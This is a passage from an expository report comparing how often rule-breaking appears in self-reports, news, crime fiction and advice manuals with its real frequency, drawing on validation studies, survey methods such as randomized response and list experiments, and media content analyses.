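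Speeding on the open road is closer to the die-roll pattern. Of the British cars that broke the 30 mph limit, fewer than one in ten were more than 10 mph over it. On motorways, the share was about one in six. These figures come from roadside counters in free-flowing traffic, where drivers can speed, and a count in a traffic jam would find almost no speeding.

### Why there is no single rate to compare with text

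In most of these measurements, small violations are common and extreme ones are much rarer, and both depend heavily on what people can do without getting caught. There is therefore no single human rate of rule-bending, and a comparison with text has to match the act, its severity and the opportunity. For example, a novel about tax evasion among shopkeepers and an article about payroll clerks need different baselines, even if both describe people from the same town.

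Whether written accounts overstate or understate speeding can depend on how far over the limit a trip must be to count. If people are five times as likely to write about a speeding trip as about any other trip, but leave the speeding out of half of those accounts, then at the British conduct rate of 43% on 30 mph roads, about 40% of all accounts would mention speeding, slightly below the real rate. If only trips more than 10 mph over the limit count, the conduct rate is 4%. Under the same assumptions, about 9% of accounts would mention such a trip, more than twice the real rate.

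## What people report about themselves, checked against records

The speeding example assumed that drivers leave half of their violations out of what they write. Nobody seems to have measured that share for letters or memoirs, but survey researchers measure something close to it by asking people whether they broke a rule and comparing the answers with separate evidence.

### How a validation study works

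A validation study checks what people report about themselves against records. The simplest version compares totals. If 70% of a sample say they voted and official turnout was 60%, something is wrong with the answers, the sample or both. A stronger version matches each person's answer to that person's record.

False denials and false admissions may cancel out in a survey's total, so only matching each person's answer to their own record can separate the two. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people broke a rule, that 40 of them deny it, and that 40 innocent people say they did it. The survey would still count 100 rule-breakers, even though 80 of its answers are wrong.

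*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) compared what people admitted with how much they cheated in an online game played by about 6,500 Americans. Players predicted a die roll in their heads and won $2 if they said they had been right. One in six should have won, and the surplus of winners showed that about 25% of all players had cheated. When some of the players were later asked directly whether they had reported honestly, only about 10% of the cheaters admitted that they hadn't.

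Other participants played a version in which they had to roll a six on screen, so they could guess that the researchers would see the result. About 5% cheated, and about 70% of those admitted it when asked directly. That 70% comes from only about 20 people, and people who cheat in plain view may be unusual. Still, it suggests that people are much more willing to admit something they think the questioner can check.

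### Drug tests

*Validity of self-reported substance use* compares urine tests from members of an Iranian youth cohort with their own reports of drug use in the previous 72 hours. Of those who tested positive for opium, 39% had reported using it. The figure was 20% for methadone, 10% for cannabis and zero for amphetamine.

*Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes community surveys in Chicago and Puerto Rico in which tests revealed considerably more cocaine and heroin use than people reported. It also quotes a US national study that found that most people aged 12 to 25 reported their recent drug use accurately. But most people that age have no recent use to report. If 10% of a group use a drug and all of them deny it, 90% of the group's answers are still accurate.

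Drug tests can also be wrong, especially for cannabis. In *Substance use assessment*, a small study of 75 people, 24% tested positive for MDMA but only 16% reported using it. For cannabis, 53% reported use but only 43% tested positive, probably because hair tests often miss occasional users. *Validity of self-report measures of cannabis use compared to biological samples*, a review of studies of women of reproductive age, found errors in both directions. In one study, questions about cannabis use in pregnancy identified only 34% of the women who tested positive. In another, only 35% of the 92 women who reported use had a positive urine test.

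For lifetime drug use, a person's earlier answer can serve as the record. Fendrich and Vaughn compared the same young Americans' answers from 1984 and 1988. Nearly 19% of those who had reported using cocaine later said they never had. For marijuana, the figure was nearly 12%. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* cites research that attributes such reversals more to forgetting, misunderstanding and carelessness than to deliberate distortion. But forgetting doesn't easily explain why people retracted cocaine use more often than marijuana use, unless many of them had tried cocaine only once.

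### Electoral rolls

Voting is a duty rather than a rule in most countries, but people overreport it in much the same way. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites a meta-analysis of 130 election surveys in 43 countries, in which reported turnout averaged 13 percentage points above official turnout. In two large American surveys of the 2016 election, the gap was at least 15 points.

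Lying can't explain all of this. People who don't vote are probably less willing to answer a long survey about politics, so the sample may contain too many voters. Matching respondents to the electoral roll doesn't reliably settle the matter. *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* found that several plausible matching methods miss many people who are registered. A misspelled name or an old address can make it appear that a truthful voter lied.

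An experiment by Hanmer, Banks and White avoids some of these problems. The researchers told some respondents that they would check answers against public records, and over-reporting of voting fell. The warning couldn't have changed whether people had voted, so people must have been able to avoid at least some of the false claims when they had a reason to.

### Police and court records

In *Who Is Telling the Truth?*, Preisendörfer and Wolter (2014) surveyed 495 people with a criminal conviction, and 63% admitted it. The rate was 67% by mail and 58% face to face. Women, older people and better-educated people were less likely to admit their convictions. Everyone in the sample had a conviction, so the design could not detect false admissions.

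False admissions do occur. In *Comparing Self-Reports and Official Records of Arrests*, Maxfield, Weiler and Widom (2000) compared self-reported arrests with official records for nearly 1,200 young American adults, over half of whom had suffered abuse or neglect as children. Thornberry and Krohn (2003) recount the results in *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime*: 73% of those with an arrest on record reported one, as did 21% of those without. Some of that 21% may have been telling the truth, since courts seal records, police lose them and suspects give false names.

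Arrests and convictions cover only offences that the authorities know about. In *Measuring serious violence perpetration*, Cornish, Teyhan and colleagues (2025) looked at violence more broadly, using questionnaires from a study that has followed children born around Bristol in the early 1990s. The questionnaires asked about hitting someone with the intention of really hurting them and about carrying a weapon. At age 20, 12.9% of the men who answered reported such conduct in the past year. In the local police records, the yearly figure for men did not exceed 1.7% at any age in the study.

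Of 2,459 men who answered at least once, 483 reported violence. About 8% of these men had a police record for serious violence, compared with 1% of the others. These rounded figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the men with a police record had reported violence themselves, close to the admission rate for convictions. More than nine in ten of the men who admitted violence had no such record, so the men's answers revealed far more violence than the police files did.

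The study also lost many of its most violent members. Only 4% of men with a police record for serious violence before age 20 filled in the questionnaire at 25, compared with 22% of other men. The missing men didn't deny anything, so this is selection rather than concealment. When Cornish and colleagues used the police data to estimate the missing answers, the share of men reporting violence rose by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on age.

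Tourangeau and Yan's review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) found that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether people have anything embarrassing to report and the survey's design. That fits the range here, from about 10% of the secret cheaters to 73% of those with an arrest on record, so no single rate of concealment could apply to every kind of text.

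### Questions that hide the answer

If people conceal things because they fear exposure, a method that makes exposure impossible should help. In one version of randomized response, each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads must say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't show whether that person broke the rule.

Suppose 1,000 people do this and 560 say "yes". About 500 of them said so because of the coin. The other 60 were among the roughly 500 people who answered the question, so the estimated rate is 60/500, or 12%.

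A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question inside a count. Half of the sample sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019, *Meta-Analysis of Experimental Studies on the Performance of the Item Count Technique*). If the short list averages 1.90 and the long list 2.02, the estimate is again 12%.

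List experiments usually produce somewhat more admissions than direct questions. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* combined 246 results from 54 studies and found an average increase of about nine percentage points, which matters a great deal if 5% admit something when asked directly and much less if 50% do. PoliSciData's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, which summarizes research by Blair and colleagues on 30 years of list experiments, describes the bias in direct questions as often below 10 points and sometimes negligible. But many of those experiments are about political opinions, which may be easier to admit than theft.

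For a long time, researchers judged these methods mostly by whether they raised the number of admissions. Höglinger and Jann tested the assumption that more admissions meant a better method by assigning some players in their dice games to one of three kinds of randomized response. Two of the three, including one in which chance sometimes dictated the answer, did no better than asking directly.

The other kind, the crosswise model, classified people less accurately overall than the direct question did. Respondents see a sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Among those who cheated on the secret prediction, this method raised the estimated admission rate from 10% to almost 30%. But it also counted about 11% of the honest players as cheaters, and about 12%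 in the game with the visible roll.

Confused answers can produce this result. Suppose nobody has broken the rule. About 16% of mothers have a birthday in January or February, so 84% of respondents should say "same", because both of their answers are "no". If a fifth of the respondents answer at random instead, only about 77% will say "same", and the standard formula will give a rule-breaking rate of 10%. A slightly larger share of random answers would explain what Höglinger and Jann found, although they couldn't establish the cause.

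The coin method can also give an estimate that is too low, because some innocent people refuse to say "yes" even when the coin toss requires it. If only 470 of the 1,000 say "yes", the estimated rate is minus 6%, which is impossible. One of the methods that Höglinger and Jann tested produced a slightly negative estimate.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, also found false admissions with the crosswise model. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, warn that several such techniques can count innocent people as guilty. A high estimate from an indirect method is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a low one from a direct question. The problem is worst for rare offences, where a small share of confused answers can outnumber the real offenders.

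### What scientists report about themselves and their colleagues

Surveys can also get around people's reluctance to incriminate themselves by asking about others. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct and their colleagues'. About 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once, while about 14% knew of a colleague who had. Up to 34% admitted questionable research practices, which are lesser distortions such as dropping data points on a gut feeling, and up to 72% had seen them in others.

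Scientists can honestly report more falsification by colleagues than by themselves, so a higher figure for colleagues does not show that most of the guilty scientists denied it. If 2% of scientists have falsified data and each scientist would know about any falsification by seven or eight colleagues, then about 14% will know of a case. To limit how often the same case was counted, one survey asked only one person per department about cases seen there in the past three years, and 5.2% reported one.

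But scientists surely miss most of what their colleagues do with data. If 2% of scientists falsified data and their colleagues learned of only one falsifier in ten, each scientist would need about 75 colleagues for 14% of scientists to know of a falsifier. Fanelli concludes that self-reports understate misconduct, and suspects that scientists also judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves. In one study, 24% of the cases that respondents described didn't meet the official US definition of misconduct.

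Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Scientists were more likely to say they had modified results "to improve the outcome" than to say they had reported results they knew to be untrue. Among biomedical trainees in San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results in the past, but 81% said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data if it got them funding or a publication. The 81% figure combines fabrication with leaving out data and measures willingness rather than conduct, but the difference is still hard to dismiss.

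A more recent Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used randomized response with 6,813 researchers. It estimated fabrication at 4.3% and falsification at 4.2% over three years, each about twice Fanelli's figure for a whole career. Better protection may have made people more honest, but at rates this low, a small share of respondents misapplying the instructions would change the estimate substantially. The survey also found that 51% of researchers frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice.

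Psychologists report even higher rates. *Negativland*, a paper about psychology's neglect of null results, describes a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, who received 2,155 replies from American psychologists and gave them an incentive to tell the truth. The paper lists rates of 67% for selectively reporting studies that "worked" and 74% for failing to report everything measured. These figures draw partly on psychologists' guesses about their colleagues, so they are better read as estimates of how common the practices are than as admissions.

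People writing about a colleague have one fewer motive for concealment than people writing about themselves, but rumour, rivalry and repetition can distort their accounts. Text about other people is therefore not simply a corrected version of text about oneself.

### Diaries of lies

No official record covers everyday lying, so researchers ask volunteers to keep a diary of the lies they tell. These diaries show that a few people tell most of the lies, which means the average can describe almost nobody. For example, if 100 people tell 200 lies in a day, the average is two, but if five of them tell 24 each, the other 95 average less than one.

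Recording lies soon after telling them should reduce forgetting, but the diaries are still self-reports. Volunteers may leave out lies that embarrass them or that they no longer think of as lies, and those who lie most may keep the least reliable diaries. Keeping count may also make volunteers lie less.

The imbalance matters for ordinary text, too. An accurate account of a typical person's day might mention no lies, while an accurate account of a habitual liar might mention dozens. Neither would tell a reader how often the whole group lies.

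### When breaking the rule is the flattering answer

Social desirability bias leads people to give answers that make them look good to their audience, which can mean inventing offences as well as hiding them. In a group that admires fighting, claiming an invented fight can improve someone's standing. Fanelli notes that in crime surveys, women and older people tend to hide offences, while young men are the most likely to report offences they didn't commit. He expects that when scientists misreport their own misconduct, they almost always conceal it, because a reputation for honesty matters throughout their careers.

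The accuracy of self-reports also depends on the type of offence. According to *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, people are less inclined to report sexual offences and fraud, and more likely to exaggerate violence. This would make sense if toughness impresses more people than cheating does.

It is hard to tell how much over-reporting is boasting. Krohn, Lizotte and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Measures*, found that young people at high risk of serious delinquency under-reported and over-reported their arrests almost equally. But *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women* shows similar errors in a group with less obvious reason to boast. Of the women with a recorded theft offence, 34% didn't report one, while 28% of those with no recorded theft offence reported one. Poor memory and incomplete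 records could explain much of both figures.

People can also exaggerate without meaning to. Thornberry and Krohn mention respondents who reported hiding a classmate's books as theft and roughhousing with a sibling as serious assault. Researchers can remove such cases by asking "Could you tell me what you did?", but someone who reads the word "assault" in a published account can't always ask.

### From answers to text that people choose to write

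Surveys ask everyone the same question, including people who kept the rule. This removes selection, except for people who refuse to take part, so survey answers checked against records mainly show how often people hide violations (*m* in the earlier model of a written record) and how often they invent them (*f*). Surveys can't show how much more likely people are to write about breaking a rule than about following one.

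Survey answers probably understate how much people conceal in ordinary writing. A respondent who has shoplifted has to lie to hide it, but a memoirist can just leave it out. Surveys also usually promise confidentiality, while a job application or a letter to an insurer carries the writer's name, and an admission in it may cost them money. Better-educated people, who were less willing to admit a conviction, probably write a disproportionate share of published text.

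Some writing is probably franker than answers to a questionnaire. A novelist writing about a youth spent stealing cars has chosen the subject and may profit from it, and anonymous forums remove much of the risk of confessing. But people who choose to confess are unlikely to be typical offenders, so we can infer little from their candour about how frank other offenders are.

The survey figures can still put rough limits on the model. Suppose that a quarter of people cheat, as in the secret prediction game, that only 10% of cheaters' accounts admit it, and that nobody invents cheating. Text by the people involved must then understate cheating, because at most 10% of their accounts would admit it, even if cheaters wrote them all. If 63% of cheaters' accounts admitted it, the rate among the people with convictions, such text would overstate cheating once cheaters were about twice as likely as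 honest players to write about the game.

Even if an offence happens on only one occasion in 1,000 and only 10% of offenders admit it, text will overstate it when those who admit it are more than about ten times as likely to write about the occasion as people who kept the rule. A former bank robber could easily exceed that ratio, since hardly anyone writes about an ordinary visit to the bank.

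## News and crime fiction compared with official counts

Journalists and novelists mostly write about other people's rule-breaking, so they have less to hide than a memoirist or a job applicant. Their choice of which offences to write about matters more than concealment. Researchers study this choice with content analysis, in which they collect the crime stories that certain newspapers or stations ran in a given period, label each one by offence, and compare the mix with official figures for the same place. Those figures usually come from the police, but they can also come from victim surveys, which ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police.

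### How strongly news favours violent crime

In *Media Disparity?*, Dorn (2025) coded 412 front-page crime stories that three newspapers in central Arkansas published in 2024. Violent crimes made up 11% of recorded crime but 57% to 84% of the stories, depending on the newspaper.

At the paper with the lowest share of violent stories, there were 57 front-page stories about violent crime for every 43 about other crime, whereas the police recorded 11 violent crimes for every 89 others. A violent crime was therefore about 11 times as likely as another crime to produce a front-page story. At the paper with the highest share, it was about 42 times as likely. Dividing the violent share of stories by the violent share of recorded crimes gives only five to eight times, which understates the papers' preference for violence because a share can't go above 100%. Repeated stories about the same murder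 may account for some of this preference.

Older studies found much the same. *Crime, Crime News, and Crime Views* (Sheley and Ashkins, 1981) compared three months of New Orleans crime news from 1978 with police reports. Murder and robbery accounted for 12.4% of the crimes that police reported, about 45% of those in print and about 80% of those on television. EBSCO's reference article *Media Coverage of Criminal Justice* cites a Canadian study in which violent offences made up 55% of newspaper crime stories and 6% of actual crimes.

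| News source | Violent share of crime stories | Violent share of recorded crime | How many times as likely a violent crime was to produce a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans television, 1978 (murder and robbery only) | 80% | 12.4% | 28 |
| New Orleans newspapers, 1978 (murder and robbery only) | 45% | 12.4% | 6 |
| Canadian newspapers | 55% | 6% | 19 |
| Arkansas front pages, 2024 | 57–84% | 11% | 11–42 |

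The largest of these datasets comes from *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, in which Mastrorocco and Ornaghi divided the transcripts of about 293,000 American local evening newscasts from 2010 to 2017 into 8.5 million stories. A trained classifier labelled 91% of the local crime stories as violent crime and 17% as property crime, with 8% counted as both. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* puts the FBI's violent crime rate for 2022 at about a fifth of its property crime rate. If the ratio was similar during the years of the newscasts, a violent crime was roughly 27 times as likely as a property crime to get a story.

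The multiples vary too much, and the studies define violence too differently, for any one multiple to serve as a general correction. But the studies, which span nearly half a century, all found a discrepancy in the same direction.

Media researchers explain the preference by news values, the qualities that make editors think an event is worth reporting. One is rarity. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another such death isn't news, while a murder has a name and a story. Another is closeness to the audience, and EBSCO quotes a Milwaukee reporter who said a killing has more news value if readers can think it might have happened to them. Cost also matters. MediaSmarts' *Crime news norms and practices* points out that street crime is cheap to cover because police press offices supply quotes, pictures and video.

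### The mix of offences, the amount of crime and the trend

A newspaper that over-reports murder relative to theft gets the mix of offences wrong, but its readers don't necessarily overestimate how much crime there is or think it is rising.

The amount is the hardest of these to check, because crime stories have to be compared with everything else that happens, which nobody counts. Crime appears in 22% of the local stories in Mastrorocco and Ornaghi's data, but there is no obvious figure for crime's share of local life. Deaths are an exception, since officials count nearly all of them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News mentioned each cause. Homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths, but its share of coverage in the *New York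 Times* was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people, the factor was over 18,000. Results for the other two outlets were similar, despite their different politics.

The terrorism figure probably exaggerates the bias. The analysis counted articles that mentioned each cause, and an article can mention terrorism because of a war abroad or an attack decades ago. The homicide figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, but it is still good evidence that national news overstates how often Americans kill each other, relative to how often they die in other ways.

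News could exaggerate the amount of crime and still get the trend right. If reporters always covered one murder in two and one theft in 500, the number of crime stories would fall when crime fell. This fails when editors have a fixed amount of space to fill. A station that runs two crime stories every evening will still run two after crime has halved, and will have to choose less serious or more distant crimes.

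The evidence suggests that news coverage mostly does not follow crime trends. Sheley and Ashkins (1984) found that trends in the media were generally unrelated to those in police statistics, except in newspaper coverage of homicide. According to EBSCO, American crime coverage rose by more than 400% during a period when violent crime was falling. EBSCO also cites a 1978 study of a supposed wave of crimes against elderly New Yorkers. These crimes had not increased, but journalists had begun to group separate incidents under one theme, so that a mugging in Queens made a residents' meeting and a feature on a police unit newsworthy too.

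Ownership can also change how much crime a station reports. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi studied stations that the broadcaster Sinclair bought and moved towards national news. Towns that had often featured in the news became 1.8 percentage points (about 20%) less likely to appear in a crime story in a given week, compared with towns that had rarely featured. Among the towns that stations covered, those with more violent crime appeared in crime stories more often, both before and after the sale.

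In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, though the violent crime rate fell by nearly half over the period. The source of this belief is less clear, but a Pew Research Center survey of 5,146 adults in January 2024 offers a possible reason. Only 23% of those interested in broader patterns of local crime found it at least somewhat easy to stay informed about them.

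### Who appears as the offender

Journalists can also be selective about which details they include in a story. Thomas Hestermann, a German journalism professor, has tracked since 2007 how often crime reports mention where a suspect comes from. In his study of 168 television reports and 330 newspaper articles on violent crime from January to April 2025, foreign suspects appeared about three times as often as their share in police statistics would suggest, according to DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025).

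Logan reports in *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is “foreign”* that only a quarter of the television reports and a third of the print reports mentioned the suspect's origin. Among those that did, the suspect was foreign or from a recent migrant family in 94.6% of cases on television and 90.8% in print. The comparable police figure was 34.3%.

Loecher objects in *When “Overrepresentation” Is a Statistical Illusion* that counting only the reports that mention origin builds the result into the sample. The arithmetic partly supports him. If 1,000 television reports matched the police figures, 343 of the suspects would be foreign. If journalists then mentioned the origin of 69% of the foreign suspects and 2% of the German ones, about 250 reports would mention an origin, and about 95% of those would concern a foreigner. Hestermann's television figures could therefore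 arise even if journalists chose which crimes to cover without regard to nationality.

The coverage is still distorted, because it mentions origin so unevenly. Hestermann (2020) had already found that journalists usually mention origin only when the suspect is foreign. Under Germany's press code, they should mention it only when there is a legitimate public interest. A reader who ignored the reports that don't mention origin would think nearly all violent suspects were foreign, while one who assumed the suspects in those reports were German would put the foreign share at about 24%, which is too low.

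Loecher also argues that journalists pick extreme crimes, such as terrorist attacks, so a fair test would compare equally severe cases. Hestermann's best-known example is an attempt at such a comparison. In early 2025 an Afghan man allegedly drove into a crowd in Munich, killing two people, and a German man did the same in Mannheim shortly afterwards. The Munich attack received twice as many mentions. But only the Munich case raised questions of ideology, and one pair of crimes is too little evidence to settle the matter.

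The gap seems to be smaller in regional newspapers, which cover more minor offences. *Framing criminals in German regional newspapers* (Brill, Pohle and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 500 crime reports that four of these newspapers published between January and July 2024. The newspapers referred to suspects with a migration background nearly five times as often as to suspects of German origin. In Hestermann's figures, the ratio is about ten to one in print and more than 17 to one on television.

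### Offences that seldom become news

Violent crime takes up space that other offences might have had. Sacco and Fair reviewed earlier content analyses in *Images of Legal Control* and found that media accounts under-represent minor property crime and corporate and white-collar offences. MediaSmarts adds wage theft, tax evasion, housing discrimination and illegal chemical emissions. For example, it reports that news outlets ran 309 pieces in a month about a 21-second video of a shoplifter, while a $4.5 million settlement over wage theft by the pharmacy chain Walgreens received almost no general news coverage.

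This is one anecdote, and the video's format gave it an advantage. But the neglected offences share several features that are likely to keep them out of the news. They rarely have a single dramatic moment, the victims may not know they were cheated, and police press offices seldom deal with them. Some, such as small companies' underpayment of tax, are also too common for a single case to be news.

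Offences that nobody detects can't become news, and they are hard to count. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate undetected fraud at large American companies. Andersen collapsed after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen, and they had to find new auditors while journalists, investors and short sellers searched their accounts for more scandals.

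Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 30 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients and at 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If the two groups cheated equally often, at least two-thirds of the frauds at the other companies went undetected. The share would be higher if investigators also missed some frauds at the former Andersen clients. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the scandal, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them.

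Their estimates of the share of misconduct that comes to light ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the type, and their best single estimate was one-third. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. About 41% misstate their accounts, not counting clerical errors.

The method depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies had found no difference in how often the two groups had to correct their accounts, but if Andersen's clients did cheat more, fraud elsewhere was rarer than estimated. Nearly all the cases were settled before a court could rule on intent, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

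Business news as a whole might overstate how many companies commit fraud, even though undetected frauds stay hidden behind normal-looking company reports. Of 100 large companies, ten commit fraud and about three of them are found out. If the other 97 each get one article a year, the three need fewer than four articles each for fraud to feature in 10% of the coverage. A large scandal gets far more than that. A reader could then form a reasonable or even exaggerated idea of how common fraud is, while believing that about seven fraudulent companies are honest.

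### Why police figures are also selective

All these comparisons treat official figures as the truth, but police figures are incomplete. American police departments submit their counts to the FBI voluntarily, and the data contain errors that researchers have to find and correct. The data that Mastrorocco and Ornaghi used cover seven offences: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, theft and car theft. They exclude fraud, tax evasion and wage theft, so a newspaper's crime coverage could match the figures perfectly without including any white-collar crime.

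German figures have different gaps. Wollinger and Boegelein (2025) describe the figures as a by-product of police work that counts suspects but doesn't record whether a court convicted them. Drenkhahn notes that the number of suspects also depends on how many cases the police solve. If police solve a larger share of one group's crimes, that group will look more criminal.

These gaps could make the news look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose that victims report half of all violent crimes to the police but only a third of other crimes. If 11% of recorded crimes were violent, under 8% of all crimes would be, and the Arkansas papers would have exaggerated violence by more than Dorn's figures suggest. But police may instead miss fights more often than thefts, since most of the men who admitted violence in the Bristol study had no police record for it. In that case, the true share of violence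 would be higher than the recorded one and the exaggeration would be smaller.

Murder is the safest basis for comparison because few killings go unrecorded. For most other crimes, the news and the police figures miss some of the same incidents, since reporters get many of their stories from the police.

### Crime fiction

Researchers can compare the crime rate among fictional characters with the rate in a real population. George Gerbner and his colleagues did this on a large scale for American television. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reports that they had coded 1,674 programmes by 1979. They counted only clear physical violence, in which someone hurt or killed a person or credibly threatened to. Their violence index was 174 in 1979, close to its 13-year average of 178.

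Crime was at least ten times as common in prime-time television as in real life, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. Prime-time programs showed five or six violent acts an hour, and well over half of the major characters were involved in violence. In comparison, about 13% of the 20-year-old men in the Bristol study reported violence or carrying a weapon, though that figure leaves out victims.

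This is partly because plots need conflict. Gerbner and colleagues observed that writers use violence to attract attention and create tension. A murder series needs at least one killing per story, so even the quiet English villages in *Midsomer Murders* have a high homicide rate. *Homicide in Television Drama Series*, a chapter on popular crime shows, adds that these shows focus on violence by strangers, although domestic violence is more common.

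Fiction probably contains a good deal of petty rule-bending, but these counts are almost no help in estimating how much, because the researchers didn't look for it. An index of physical violence doesn't include a character who lies to a friend or falsifies a time sheet.

Crime fiction also differs from life in that its criminals usually get caught. Rhineberger-Dunn, Briggs and Rader (2016), in *Clearing Crime In Prime-Time*, studied four crime dramas and found that the police in them cleared offences at much higher rates than the national averages. Police clear an offence when they charge someone with it or identify an offender they can't arrest. In Mastrorocco and Ornaghi's data on American towns, the average clearance rate for violent crime was about 46%. The R Street Institute's *Think Cops Work Like They Do on TV?* gives rates of 27% for rape and 14% for burglary in 2023.

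Crime drama therefore overstates both how often people commit serious crimes and how often they are punished for them. Exceptions include *Dexter*, which follows a killer, and *Law and Order: SVU*, in which viewers always learn who did it but don't always see the offender punished. According to the chapter on homicide dramas, police are often the heroes, while lawyers or the law itself may stand in the way of justice. Such stories could present some rule-bending as admirable if the right person does it.

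### Whether audiences come to see a meaner world

Gerbner thought that television violence affected what viewers believed. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch more television are more likely to see the real world as television portrays it. To test this, researchers establish how television differs from reality, then ask people factual or semi-factual questions, such as how likely they are to encounter violence in a given week. One answer is closer to reality, and another, the "television answer", is closer to what television shows. The cultivation differential is how much more often heavy viewers give the television answer than light viewers from similar backgrounds.

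In one such comparison, heavy viewers thought that 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, a pattern that Gerbner called the mean world syndrome. But Gerbner and colleagues found that while white Americans expressed more mistrust the more television they watched, non-white Americans, who were more mistrustful as a group, expressed less. They called this convergence "mainstreaming". They also found stronger effects among people who lived in high-crime areas, whose surroundings seemed to confirm what they saw on television.

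Critics have objected mainly to the claim that watching television causes fear. A First Look at Communication Theory, a textbook guide, notes that a correlation between the two doesn't show this, and that few studies have followed the same people over time. Someone who lives on a dangerous street may stay in and watch television because they are already afraid. Comparing viewers with similar backgrounds helps only if researchers have measured the parts of those backgrounds that matter. The 1980 report did return to some adolescents after a year and found that the heavier viewers had become more apprehensive, but this wasn't an experiment.

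Gerbner and his co-authors replied to such criticism in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They argued that asking whether the viewing or the outlook comes first is misleading, because people grow up with television and it shapes and reflects how they live. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any correlation would fit it.

The effects are also small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 results from 66 samples and found an average effect of 0.123 for social media use. If that figure is read as a correlation, social media use would account for about 1.5% of the differences in what people believe. Small average effects can still matter across a population, but other influences could explain much of the remaining differences.

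The causal evidence is better for news than for drama. After Sinclair bought stations and cut their local crime coverage, people in those areas searched for crime-related terms less often, and fewer of them told Gallup that crime was the country's most important problem. A fall in local fear is unlikely to have caused a national company to buy the stations. However, these results measure how much attention people pay to crime, and someone can stop thinking about burglary without changing their estimate of how common it is.

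Pew found that 33% of Americans who often get local crime news are extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never get it. Pew warned that the difference may arise because worried people seek out more crime news. People also hear about local crime from those they know. 71% of adults often or sometimes hear about it from friends, family and neighbours, about as many as from local news outlets.

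Doob (1984), in *Many Realities of Crime*, found that Canadians overestimated how much crime was violent and relied largely on the media and their own experience. In New Orleans, the public's picture of violent crime also differed considerably from the police figures, but it was more realistic than television's, so people seem to discount some of what they see.

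## Manuals, official records and advice books compared with observed practice

Besides news and fiction, much writing about conduct either prescribes behavior or records it. Prescriptive text, such as a safety manual or an etiquette book, is not counted in the text share, and it misleads only readers who take it as a description of normal life. Inspection forms, case files and time sheets record how people acted on particular occasions, and these records can be false.

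### Advice to parents and wives

Parents rarely write down how they treat their children day to day, but the child-rearing manuals written for them survive in libraries. According to the encyclopedia entry *Child-Rearing Advice Literature*, historians study these manuals largely because they believe upbringing shapes the adult. They hope to learn what kind of adults a society was producing, or at least what kind it wanted.

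In *Advice to Historians on Advice to Mothers* (1975), Jay Mechling warned against treating child-rearing manuals as evidence of what parents actually did. He held that the manuals reflect cultural values. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, by contrast, had argued in 1961 that mothers read such books, took them seriously and changed how they treated their children.

An advice manual can change behaviour and still describe it poorly. Suppose that 60 of 100 parents smack their children and a manual persuades 15 of them to stop. That would be a remarkable success for a book, but 45 parents would still smack their children, and a historian who read the manual as a description of practice would miss them. People also tend to write advice when they want to change something, so a manual may describe its own period less accurately than a later period.

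To test a manual against behaviour, historians need a separate source, and they seldom have one for private life. American Heritage's *The Mosher Report* (2026) describes how popular Victorian hygiene books and marriage manuals praised women for their lack of passion. Carl Degler found a separate source on Victorian marriage in Stanford's archives. It was a set of answers to an explicit questionnaire about sex, which the Stanford physician Clelia Duel Mosher gave to middle-class American women between 1892 and 1920, according to Time's *The Sexes*. About 70% of the women were born before 1870.

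Stanford Magazine's *The Sex Scholar* reports that 35 of the 45 women said they desired sex and 34 said they had experienced orgasm. In his 1974 article, Degler concluded that the survey should make historians doubt "that the ideology was actually put into practice". He also pointed out that the advice writers disagreed, and he read the denial of women's desire as a view some of them were trying to establish.

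Feeling desire departed from what respectable books expected of a wife, though it isn't rule-bending in the usual sense. The sample is tiny, and women willing to answer such questions were probably franker than most. But they had little reason to invent feelings that the manuals told them not to have, so their answers are decent evidence that the advice was wrong about at least these women.

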